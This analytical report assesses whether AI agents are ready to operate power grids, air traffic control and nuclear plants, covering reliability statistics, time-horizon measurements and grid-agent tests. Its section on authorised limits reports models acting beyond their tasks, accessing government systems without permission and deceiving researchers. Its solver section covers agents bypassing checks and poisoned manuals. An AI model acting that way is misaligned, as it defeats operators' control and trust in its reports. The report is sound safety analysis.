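An agent that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing a 100-step job without an error. To finish 99 per cent of such jobs without an error, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 correct steps in a row to show that its error rate is that low.

Real errors often come in clusters. An agent that misreads the network in one job out of 100, and then gets every step of that job wrong, is also right on 99 per cent of steps, but it finishes 99 per cent of its jobs without an error. The calculation for independent steps can therefore underestimate how many jobs succeed. But the failed jobs are harder to rescue, because every step repeats the same mistake.

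**Checking and recovery.** An agent doesn't have to get everything right the first time if it can find and correct its mistakes. If a check after each step catches nine errors out of ten, and the agent then repeats the step, the chance of finishing the 100 steps with no uncorrected error rises from 37 to about 90 per cent, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes agents' progress at programming primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

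Recovery is possible only if the step can be undone. Suppose five of the 100 steps, such as cutting the power to a hospital, can't be undone, and the check comes too late to stop them. The chance of success falls to about 86 per cent. Those five steps account for about a third of the failed jobs and probably most of the harm.

Repeating a step also does little good if the agent always gets it wrong. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could help only with the last group.

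Newer models are still inconsistent. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the company's results for a test on real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once.

### A test on power-grid planning

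*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) tested agents on finding where new loads and generators can connect to the grid, a job that many utilities would like to automate. The researchers, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Sarajevo, built an agent from the features that published grid agents share. They ran it with two language models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and planned ten attempts at each task on each grid.

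The grids had 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). A mid-sized utility has about 1,000 and a large transmission operator about 10,000. The grids also had realistic limits. Many earlier tests used grids with unlimited line capacity, where almost any plan works.

The tasks had six levels of complexity, set by how many separate operations the agent had to chain together.

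| Level | Task | Success on 100 and 1,000 buses | Success on larger grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find every bus that could supply a new 100-megawatt load | GPT-5.4: 10 of 10 on each grid; DeepSeek: 5 of 10 on each | None |
| 2 | Check whether a new generator at each bus could give enough voltage support | 10 of 10 on each grid with both models | None |
| 3 | Add a load, then test the failure of each nearby component | None | None |
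| 4 | Find the least spare generation that covers any single failure | None | None |
| 5 | As level 3, but with two components failing together | None | None |
| 6 | As level 5, and suggest remedies | None | None |

DeepSeek's failures at level 1 show that a faulty tool can stop an agent from correcting a mistake it has noticed. In half its attempts, the agent left out part of the new load, noticed the omission, and reran the calculation with the right figures. But the tool that stored earlier results treated the corrected request as identical to the old one and returned the old answer.

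On the larger grids, the main problem was the surrounding software rather than the language models. The software copied the whole network for every calculation, which became far too slow, and it sent the model more data than the model could take in at once. Tsybina and colleagues say that a newer version of the agent can now respond to levels 1 and 2 on the 10,000-bus grid and that results will follow.

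The agent's failures from level 3 upwards are more worrying. With GPT-5.4, the agent spent its effort working out what counts as a component failure and exploring the grid, and never sent a component failure to the solver, the program that calculates power flows. With DeepSeek, it added the load and in one attempt listed the component failures it should test, but got no further. Tsybina and colleagues think the agent needs many more ready-made functions and much more detailed reference material, or perhaps a language model trained specifically for engineering. They didn't test these remedies.

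Even GPT-5.4's perfect record at levels 1 and 2 is limited evidence of reliability. Forty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.5 per cent, and these were repeated attempts at two tasks on two grids. Tsybina and colleagues also found that both models sometimes picked the wrong numbers out of correct solver results or drew conclusions that the numbers didn't support.

A second study got better results by leaving the agent less to work out. Etingov and Biswas (2026), in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, wrote out the procedure for each kind of study, including the inputs it needs, the order of the steps and what to do if something fails. Their agents could use a commercial grid simulator only through 21 approved functions. In one test, an engineer typed a single request to simulate a short circuit on a model of the Texas grid. The agent loaded the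 case, applied the fault five seconds into the simulation, cleared it 0.3 seconds later and extracted the results.

Etingov and Biswas call this a proof of concept. They didn't repeat the tests systematically, so the study can't provide a success rate, but it does suggest that some failures in the Oak Ridge test came from missing instructions that engineers could write.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

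METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete with a given probability. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how each agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the agent's 50 per cent horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent can run unattended.

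The horizon is much shorter at an 80 per cent success rate. METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, were about 14.5 hours at 50 per cent and just over an hour at 80 per cent. METR later corrected a mistake in its analysis and lowered the 50 per cent figure to about 12 hours. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, so Opus 4.6 is one of the strongest models with a usable figure.

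METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Its curve can still give a rough idea. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

GPT-5's two horizons imply that k is about 0.81. Setting P to 0.99 then gives a task of about 30 seconds.

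That figure is only an illustration, because the curve may have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small change in an agent's success rate could also move its 80 per cent horizon a long way within the 2-to-30-minute range.

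The human times are uncertain too. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The charts are therefore better evidence that agents are improving quickly than evidence of what any one agent can do.

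### From software tasks to control rooms

An 80 per cent success rate is far too low for critical control. An agent that did ten jobs a day in a control room would fail at two a day on average. A utility that would accept one failure in 10,000 jobs expects, at the same workload, about one failure every three years.

Some failures are harmless. An agent that completes 80 per cent of its jobs and hands the rest to an operator, having changed nothing, could be safe, unlike one that completes 99 per cent and disconnects a hospital in the other 1 per cent. Time horizons don't distinguish between these failures, so they can't measure how often an agent takes a harmful action, which is what a utility most needs to know.

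The tasks are also easier than control-room work. METR designed them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark. A coding agent can run its code, read the error message and try again within seconds, and a failed attempt does little harm. A grid operator often depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which substation has an unreliable switch, and can't test a switching action on the real network. METR has found similar rates of improvement in other fields but very different horizons, and it reports that agents do worse on messier tasks.

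Results from real workplaces support this caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46 per cent of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model that was already eight months old, implies a success rate of about 68 per cent for a three-hour task. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different models and work, but one would expect the workplace rate to be lower. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

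Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The first claim seems right. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six current models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. But OpenAI's figures show fast progress. Its success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23 per cent in March.

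METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on work that a computer can check but remained weaker on work that needs judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Running a grid involves both kinds of work. A computer can check whether a line is overloaded, but deciding which district should lose power first takes judgement.

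### Staying within authorised limits

An agent can also complete its task by doing something it had no permission to do. Success rates may include these cases, so testers have to check for them separately.

Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cyber security tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

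The tests were simulations, so the model didn't attack any real system. OpenAI also reports in its documentation that GPT-6 Astra kept to more of its safety restrictions overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be true, since a model can break its restrictions less often than its predecessor and still break them sometimes. But a more capable agent may do more damage when it breaks them, so a utility can't assume that fewer violations mean less harm.

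Agents have also exceeded their permissions on real systems. In Australia, an OpenAI agent accessed several government websites and systems without authorisation. Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë* reports that the organisations affected include Victoria's health department and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised for its response and accepted that it should have shared its first findings sooner. It promised to fund security measures and set up a task force on the risks of autonomous agents.

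Similar incidents involved the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that nobody's private data were stolen in the cases it had reviewed, and that in some of them the agents were looking for public information. This makes the harm smaller, but it also shows that an agent can cross a boundary while pursuing a harmless goal, such as looking up public statistics.

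In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised limits and on telling users what it had done.

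Both faults would be serious in a control room. An agent that works around obstacles might bypass an interlock, a device that stops anyone from energising a line while a crew is working on it. And if the agent's account of its own actions is unreliable, operators need separate records from the switches and meters to find out what went wrong.

These incidents don't show how often agents break their limits, because that would also require a count of the jobs in which they didn't. OpenAI's decision is some evidence that testing can catch the problem before release. The company released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. The launch results that IBTimes UK describes cover the quality and cost of the model's work, so a utility would still need to test whether the model stays within its permissions.

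### The case for using agents now

Supporters of agents can argue that most of this evidence will soon be out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Several of the failures in the Oak Ridge test came from ordinary software faults, which programmers know how to fix.

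But rapid improvement also worsens the software update problem described earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after about 11 weeks. An agent doing one job an hour, day and night, would finish about 1,800 jobs in that time, and even a perfect record would only support a claim that it fails less than once in 600 jobs. A utility could avoid frequent updates by running a model on its own computers and leaving it unchanged. Etingov and Biswas recommend considering this for security reasons too, but warn that such models may be worse at complex engineering.

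A better argument is that an agent doesn't have to be reliable if it can't do much harm. *SoK*, a survey of security risks in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), calls this "bounded deployment". The operator limits what the agent can do, which systems it can connect to, and how much damage a mistake could cause. For example, a power grid agent might be allowed to read measurements and propose actions in one zone but have no password for operating switches.

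### Letting a solver decide

In the most developed version of this idea, the agent proposes actions and a deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same input, enforces the physical limits.

Suppose four identical lines carry 240 megawatts from a windy region to a city. Each carries 60 megawatts and has a limit of 100. The agent reads a crew's request to repair line 2 and proposes disconnecting the line. The solver calculates that the other three lines would then carry 80 megawatts each, which is within the limit. But the grid must also survive the loss of one more line. If another line failed, the remaining two would carry 120 megawatts each, which is over the limit, so the solver rejects the proposal and reports why.

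The agent then proposes another plan. Before anyone disconnects line 2, a wind farm will cut its output by 50 megawatts and a power station near the city will produce 50 more. The lines would then carry only 190 megawatts in total, so if another line failed while line 2 was out, the remaining two would carry 95 megawatts each. The plan passes the solver's check, and the control system carries it out in that order. If the agent never finds a plan that passes, line 2 stays connected and the crew waits.

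Placing a solver between the agent and the switches is much safer than telling the agent the limits and hoping it stays within them. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a written instruction can't force a language model to do anything, and that penalising violations during training makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out. The solver blocks every plan that breaks one of its rules, however confident or persuasive the agent sounds.

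**What the solver can't check.** Suppose the crew is going to work on line 3, but the agent misreads the request and plans to disconnect line 2. The four lines are identical, so the plan passes the solver's checks and line 3 stays live. Crews test a line before touching it because one check isn't enough. The solver can't detect a bad goal either. Cutting off the whole city would satisfy every line limit, since the lines would carry nothing. Engineers can add a rule that certain customers must stay connected, but only if they anticipate the need for it.

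False data can also defeat the check. If a faulty meter shows 190 megawatts when the lines are carrying 220, the solver will approve the second plan. Losing another line would then put 110 megawatts on each of the last two. Thapa and colleagues describe how an attacker could cause a similar error by corrupting a manual or notes that an AI assistant consults, so that it recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine. A solver with its own measurements would catch the action if it overloaded a line, but it might miss a change to a protective relay's settings, which would do no harm until the next fault.

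The solver also checks only the rules and equipment in its model. One that calculates line currents but not voltage will pass a plan that leaves the city's voltage too low. A neighbouring operator may change the flows between the check and the action. A person who reviews each proposal could catch some of these errors, subject to the limits on human review described earlier.

Finally, the design fails if the agent can reach the equipment without going through the solver. This is a practical concern because the incidents of 2026 involved agents that used systems nobody had meant them to use. The utility therefore has to keep the agent off any network that would give it direct access to the switches, and hire people to look for a way around the solver before an agent finds one.

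### Ratings

Solver-checked switching is the closest of these uses to being ready for unsupervised operation. It arguably already deserves "moderately ready" for one kind of action in one zone, because the solver, not the agent, enforces the limits. But the published grid tests cover planning studies, and none measures how often an agent proposes an action that is physically safe but still wrong.

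| Use of a general-purpose agent | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple connection studies for an engineer, on grids of up to about 1,000 buses | Moderately ready | Approved functions only; the engineer checks the inputs and takes the figures directly from the solver |
| Studies of component failures and their remedies | Not ready | Trials only, except for standard simulations with a written procedure and an engineer who checks each result |
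| Switching actions that a solver checks and nobody approves | Not ready | Shadow trials, with a count of proposals that pass the solver but are wrong |
| Running a control room with broad access to its systems | Not ready | Simulation only, with no connection to the real grid |

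## Why does the same function get different ratings in different sectors?

The same function gets different ratings partly because mistakes do more damage in some sectors than in others. A driverless car can usually stop when its software can't handle a situation, but stopping a power grid cuts off the people who depend on it. Ratings also differ because some sectors offer far fewer chances to find out how often mistakes happen.

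### What raises or lowers a rating

How rare errors need to be depends first on how large the loss is and whether anyone can undo it. Software that overcools a data centre wastes some electricity. Software that cancels 1,000 hospital appointments by mistake causes more trouble, but staff can restore the bookings the next morning. Software that gives one patient a fatal dose of a drug causes a loss that nobody can undo.

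Errors do less harm when somebody has time to catch them, or when the system has a safe fallback. A grid operator has hours to reject a bad plan for the next day. When retinal screening software can't read a photograph, it refers the patient to a specialist, so the only burden is one appointment.

Some failures also spread. A pharmacy robot that drops a bottle spoils one prescription, but when a power line switches off, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overheat and switch off too.

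Other factors affect how easily anyone can measure the error rate. When a navigation app predicts a 30-minute journey, its developers can find out within the hour whether it was right, and they can check an enormous number of journeys this way. A utility preparing for severe ice storms may see three in 30 years. Simulators can supply some of the missing cases. They work best where engineers know the equations, as they do for the current in a power line, and less well for events such as a pilot mishearing an instruction or a repair crew getting stuck in traffic.

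Evidence is often scarcest in the sectors that need it most. Airlines, grid operators and nuclear plants have spent decades making disasters rare, so developers have few real ones to learn from, and any new system has to match a very good safety record.

### Why expected loss isn't enough

Suppose two AI systems each make one error in every 10,000 decisions. The first books hospital appointments. It makes a million decisions a year, and staff can put each error right for $50. The second switches lines on a regional power grid. It makes only 1,000 decisions a year, but an error blacks out the region and costs $500 million. The expected yearly losses are:

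Appointments: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $50 = $5,000

Grid: 1,000 × 1/10,000 × $500,000,000 = $50,000,000

The grid system makes a thousandth as many errors as the appointment system, but its expected loss is 10,000 times as large. To match the appointment system's expected loss, it could make only one error in 100 million decisions. By the rule of three, demonstrating that error rate would take 300 million decisions without an error, or 300,000 years of operation.

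The danger to the grid is greater than even these figures show. The hospital will lose between $4,000 and $6,000 almost every year, so it can budget for the errors. The grid company will lose nothing in nine years out of ten and at least $500 million in the other. If it saves $50 million a year, it will need ten years to cover one blackout, and there is a 63 per cent chance of a blackout in that time.

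The average also depends on events that may never have happened. Suppose one blackout in 100 spreads to neighbouring regions and costs $50 billion. The average loss per blackout then nearly doubles, to $995 million, but the company would expect such an event only once in 1,000 years. An analyst who estimated the average loss from the company's records would almost certainly underestimate it by about half.

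Harm can also grow faster than the size of the failure, and some harm, such as death, can't be compensated with money. A ten-day blackout may do much more than ten times the harm of a one-day blackout, because hospital generators run out of fuel and water pumps stop.

Expected loss would be a reasonable basis for many decisions if the estimate included all of these harms, at least for a national government that can absorb the losses from a very bad year. But the estimate is least reliable for the events that contribute most to it.

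### Power grids

CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains that operators have to manage a grid continuously in real time. If a controller freezes, demand keeps changing. Operators can disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, but this fallback is a blackout for the customers they disconnect. Restarting a grid after a complete collapse can take days, partly because most large power stations need outside electricity to start.

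One operator's decisions also affect all the others. In a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated what might happen as more of a grid's operators adopt AI. Some operators run generators and try to keep their costs down. The others, called aggregators, supply consumers and earn money from the power those consumers use. All operators pay a large penalty if total supply and demand don't match.

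At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random and lets it change how much power it generates or draws. The operator usually chooses the option that benefits it most, but occasionally chooses a poor one. The sum of the operators' benefits, costs and penalties measures the performance of the whole grid.

The researchers represented AI by giving some operators one of four advantages: considering every possible option instead of only those close to their current one, acting more often, losing their network connection half as often, or picking the best option more reliably. They tested one to twelve AI operators with each advantage and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps.

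Only the wider choice of options caused problems. With three AI operators of each kind, the grid quickly reached its best performance and mostly stayed there. With more than three, it reached that level even faster, but a growing number of runs then fell into a much worse state that was hard to leave.

An operator with every option available occasionally makes a huge change that nobody else can offset, while one limited to small changes can make only small mistakes, which the next operator can usually correct. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI operators to small changes, the grid became stable again, although it performed worse than it had with just a few unrestricted AI operators.

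This is weak evidence about real grids. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they built theirs on. Their version could fall into the bad state even before they added AI. It also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, which are how the worst blackouts spread.

The simulated AI is also unrealistic. It has a longer list of options but is just as likely to pick a bad one, whereas real software that considers more options might also be better at avoiding bad ones. Tapia and colleagues did test better choices, but separately from the longer list, so their main result doesn't cover an operator with both advantages. RAND later told the public that operators without AI had struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. In the simulation, those operators had fewer ways to respond, but they weren't confused.

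Still, the simulations are a good reason to treat the number of AI controllers on a grid as one of the operating conditions. A controller that works well as the only one on its grid needs a new assessment when neighbouring utilities install their own.

The safest gains may come from outside the control room, in heating and cooling buildings, where a software mistake leaves an office cold. RAND also modelled a very cold week in Europe in which AI adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. This more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent, while automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

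Grid operators are also trying out AI that advises them. California's grid operator is testing Genie, a set of AI agents that each handle part of outage processing and make recommendations to staff, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* sorts grid software by whether AI is absent, planned, added from outside or built in, but the data are vendors' claims that the laboratory says it has not tested, so buyers can't rely on them.

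### Air traffic control

Air traffic control has only a partial fallback, because controllers can keep aircraft on the ground but those already in the air need instructions until they land. Two airliners 40 nautical miles apart and flying towards each other at 480 knots each would meet in two and a half minutes.

The US has started with a less time-pressured part of air traffic management. In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART, a tool that uses about 200 data sources, such as weather and runway closures, to suggest better routes and schedules. It advises the traffic managers who plan the flow of flights across the country, while controllers still keep the aircraft apart. The head of the company that built SMART said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the tool never makes a decision. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool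 in Washington airspace* reports that FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion, and that the aim is to reduce delays, not to improve safety.

Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the FAA took less than two months to extend the tool from the Washington, DC, area to all 22 centres that handle aircraft between airports. In October, House Democrats had asked the government's audit agency to examine the tool. They wrote that front-line staff apparently had little or no say in its development and had received limited training.

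Three days after the expansion, a nationwide ground stop led to delays and cancellations for more than a million people. Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* reports that the FAA and the developer denied that SMART was responsible. The transportation secretary blamed a project to replace copper wiring, which had sent too much data through the network. If he is right, the incident is not evidence against SMART's advice, but it does suggest that the FAA should test whether SMART is safe to use when a shared network fails and many of its 200 data sources become unavailable at once.

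**Project Bluebird** is a British project to develop AI controllers for the much harder job of keeping aircraft apart. NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, is working with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to build the controllers and test them in a simulation of UK airspace. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues gave two of them the exams that NATS's human trainees take (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026).

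Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets its safety requirements. Neither is a neural network trained on data, so their results aren't evidence of how well a neural network would do.

Each controller handled three 30-minute exercises it had not seen before. An instructor watched each exercise and wrote a report, and a separate assessor used the reports to decide whether the controller was satisfactory in four areas.

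| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A trainee must be satisfactory in every area to pass, so both controllers failed. Neither let any two aircraft come within both 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other, the limit in these exercises, but the instructors apply a stricter standard. If one aircraft needs to climb through the height at which another is flying, a controller could calculate that the two will pass seven miles apart and approve the whole climb. Trainees learn instead to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until it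 has passed, so that the two stay apart even if the wind changes, a pilot reacts late or no further instruction arrives. The assessor recorded six failures by Hawk to ensure separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction.

This kind of grading provides much more information than counting near misses, because an instructor can learn from every instruction, including those that happened to turn out well. By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a loss of separation is still compatible with a rate as high as two losses an hour.

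The grades seem reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 exercises, some done by trainees and some by AI. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement, and they were about as consistent when grading AI as when grading trainees.

But even a pass would not mean that an AI was close to controlling real flights. The exams come from a five-month basic course at the start of a controller's training and use invented airspace. The researchers also left out radio communication, which the software handled automatically, and fixed the handovers between sectors in advance.

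In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS blames the first failure mainly on a lack of processing power, which forced the team to limit how far ahead one controller could plan. Faster computers would probably help, but Hawk improved after its developers changed its logic, and it still failed on safety.

The next step is a live shadow trial, which *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes as the first in the world for a sector of airspace. Karp and Iannotta report in *Aerospace America* that the project planned it for 2026. The AI would receive live flight data but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with the on-duty controllers' performance.

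The simulator has to be very accurate for this comparison to work. Once the AI turns an aircraft that the human controller left alone, the simulated traffic no longer matches the real traffic, and only the simulator can predict what would have followed. Real aircraft also climb at different rates when given the same instruction, which is one reason *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities instead of a single predicted path. NATS already uses the simulator for a less demanding job, assessing people who apply to become controllers.

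### Nuclear plants

Unlike a grid, a nuclear reactor can stop within seconds, but it can't cool down that quickly. Control rods end the chain reaction, but immediately afterwards the fuel still gives off about 6 per cent of its full-power heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and three of them melted down. A safe fallback for a reactor therefore has to include both shutdown and days of reliable cooling.

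The best-known use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant is a document search tool that doesn't operate any equipment. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use Neutron Enterprise, from the start-up Atomic Canyon, to search its huge collection of technical documents. If the tool returns the wrong page, an engineer who reads the original will probably notice.

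Document assistance can still do harm if people stop checking its output. A wrong valve pressure in a summary could end up in a maintenance order, and the crew would follow it. The plant can limit this risk by requiring staff to copy every safety-related figure from the approved document. A search tool that recommends which procedure to follow provides decision support, and during an emergency nobody may have time to check its answer.

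AI could also forecast which pumps and valves will need repair. If the AI misses a worn pump, the next scheduled inspection may still find it, as long as the plant doesn't use the forecasts as a reason to inspect less often.

Experiments with control are at a much earlier stage. In 2025 Tunkle and colleagues trained software by reinforcement learning to adjust the power of a simulated microreactor as demand changed. The software followed demand more closely than a conventional controller in short tests but less closely in five-hour tests, where it still stayed within 1 per cent of its target. The tests used a simplified model of the reactor and covered only the routine task of following demand, not accidents.

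In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network trained in a simulator had controlled the magnets of an experimental fusion machine in Lausanne, holding the hot plasma in several shapes. Each run lasted only a few seconds, and when control fails in such a machine, the plasma cools and the reaction stops. This makes it a far safer place to experiment than a power reactor, but also a poor guide to how such software would perform in one.

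Nuclear power has some advantages for testing. Physicists understand a reactor's normal behaviour well, and operators already train in full-scale simulators of their control rooms. A developer could run a learned controller in these simulators for thousands of hours. These advantages don't outweigh the size and permanence of the possible loss, particularly since conventional controllers already do the job and AI would add little.

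### Are institutions the real obstacle?

Many people who work with AI would instead say that the technology is often good enough, but that slow institutions, too little money and the fear of being sued hold it back. One way to test this explanation is to ask which uses could safely go ahead if law, funding and insurance were no longer obstacles.

The explanation fits some forecasting and advice well. The company behind SMART had already built a similar tool that Alaska Airlines and other carriers use to plan routes. The FAA, whose head has called its facilities archaic and said its data architecture is 50 years old, came to it later. In scoring AI on the grid, Londagin also attributes much of the slow progress in planning to finance and regulation.

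Liability can discourage companies from adopting even a sound AI tool. Suppose a tool's advice would save a grid company $10 million a year, but the company must pass all of the savings on to its customers, while its managers would take the blame for any blackout that followed bad advice. The managers would have little reason to buy the tool.

Unsupervised operation, by contrast, is held back by the systems' own failures. Even if regulators approved Hawk, it would still give instructions that its examiners consider unsafe. Waymo had plenty of money and permission to drive on California's freeways, but lost that permission because its cars drove into construction zones. General-purpose agents failed at studies of component failures on simulated grids, where no law or insurer restricted them.

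Institutions can also adopt AI too quickly. The FAA expanded SMART nationwide while lawmakers were still waiting for answers about its testing, and RAND expects energy companies to face enormous pressure to use AI to cut costs.

The two explanations overlap because institutions influence what evidence exists. Regulators are unlikely to let a learned controller run a power reactor without a good record, and the controller can't build that record until someone lets it run. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an independent AI controller "would rightly take a very long time to regulate", and that the project would therefore turn to more realistic uses in the short to medium term. A good system could therefore stay at "not ready" for years. The rating would still be correct because it describes the evidence, but the remedy would be to fund shadow trials and better simulators rather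 than build another model.

### Ratings

No official body has issued ratings on this scale, so the ratings below are all judgements. Regulators have authorised some of the systems, such as the retinal screening software, but a rating here doesn't imply approval.

Advice to air traffic managers is rated "moderately ready" because controllers keep aircraft apart by their own methods, so a bad suggestion is much more likely to cause a delay than a collision. This rating is the most open to dispute. Someone could argue for "not ready", because SMART has been in use for only a few months and its auditors have yet to report.

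| Function | Sector and job | Rating | Conditions | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Grid: demand, wind and solar power | Moderately ready | The utility tests it on peak days and keeps the old method | Few dangerous days to test on |
| Forecasting | Air traffic: congestion | Moderately ready | Managers keep their existing tools and compare the results | Fast feedback but a short record |
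| Forecasting | Nuclear: equipment that needs repair | Moderately ready | Scheduled inspections continue | Inspections can catch what it misses |
| Forecasting | Driving: journey times | Ready | Ordinary journeys, not emergency services | Fast feedback and small losses |
| Forecasting | Medicine: deterioration in hospital | Moderately ready | A controlled trial and a local shadow trial support it | Treatment distorts the feedback |
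| Decision support | Grid: relieving overloads a day ahead | Moderately ready | Operators check plans in a separate simulation | Hours to intervene |
| Decision support | Air traffic: routes and schedules | Moderately ready | Staff review each suggestion; no advice on keeping aircraft apart | Controllers provide a separate layer of safety |
| Decision support | Nuclear: finding the right procedure | Moderately ready | Staff read the original document; not for emergencies | Easy to check |
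| Decision support | Driving: choice of route | Ready | The driver watches the road and can ignore the advice | Easy to reverse |
| Decision support | Medicine: breast screening | Ready | Programmes like Sweden's; a radiologist reads every scan | A large trial that counted missed cancers |
| Unsupervised operation | Grid: switching by learned software | Not ready | Shadow trials only | Failures spread and the grid can't stop |
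| Unsupervised operation | Air traffic: keeping aircraft apart | Not ready | Simulation and shadow trials only | Minutes to intervene, and aircraft can't stop |
| Unsupervised operation | Nuclear: reactor control by learned software | Not ready | Simulation only | Size and permanence of the loss |
| Unsupervised operation | Driving: Waymo's taxis on city streets | Moderately ready | Established areas, with the restrictions given earlier | The car can usually stop |
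| Unsupervised operation | Medicine: screening for diabetic eye disease | Ready | Adults in the approved group, with a specialist available | Referral is a cheap and safe fallback |

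## What do regulators require before human supervision is removed?

Most regulators require a company to show that its AI system is safe enough for a stated use. They rarely require a person to approve every action the system takes, though the European Union (EU) does require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The rules differ more in who checks the evidence. An outside body examines most AI medical devices, but a company that sells AI for use in European power grids may only have to assess its own system.

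### Permission and readiness

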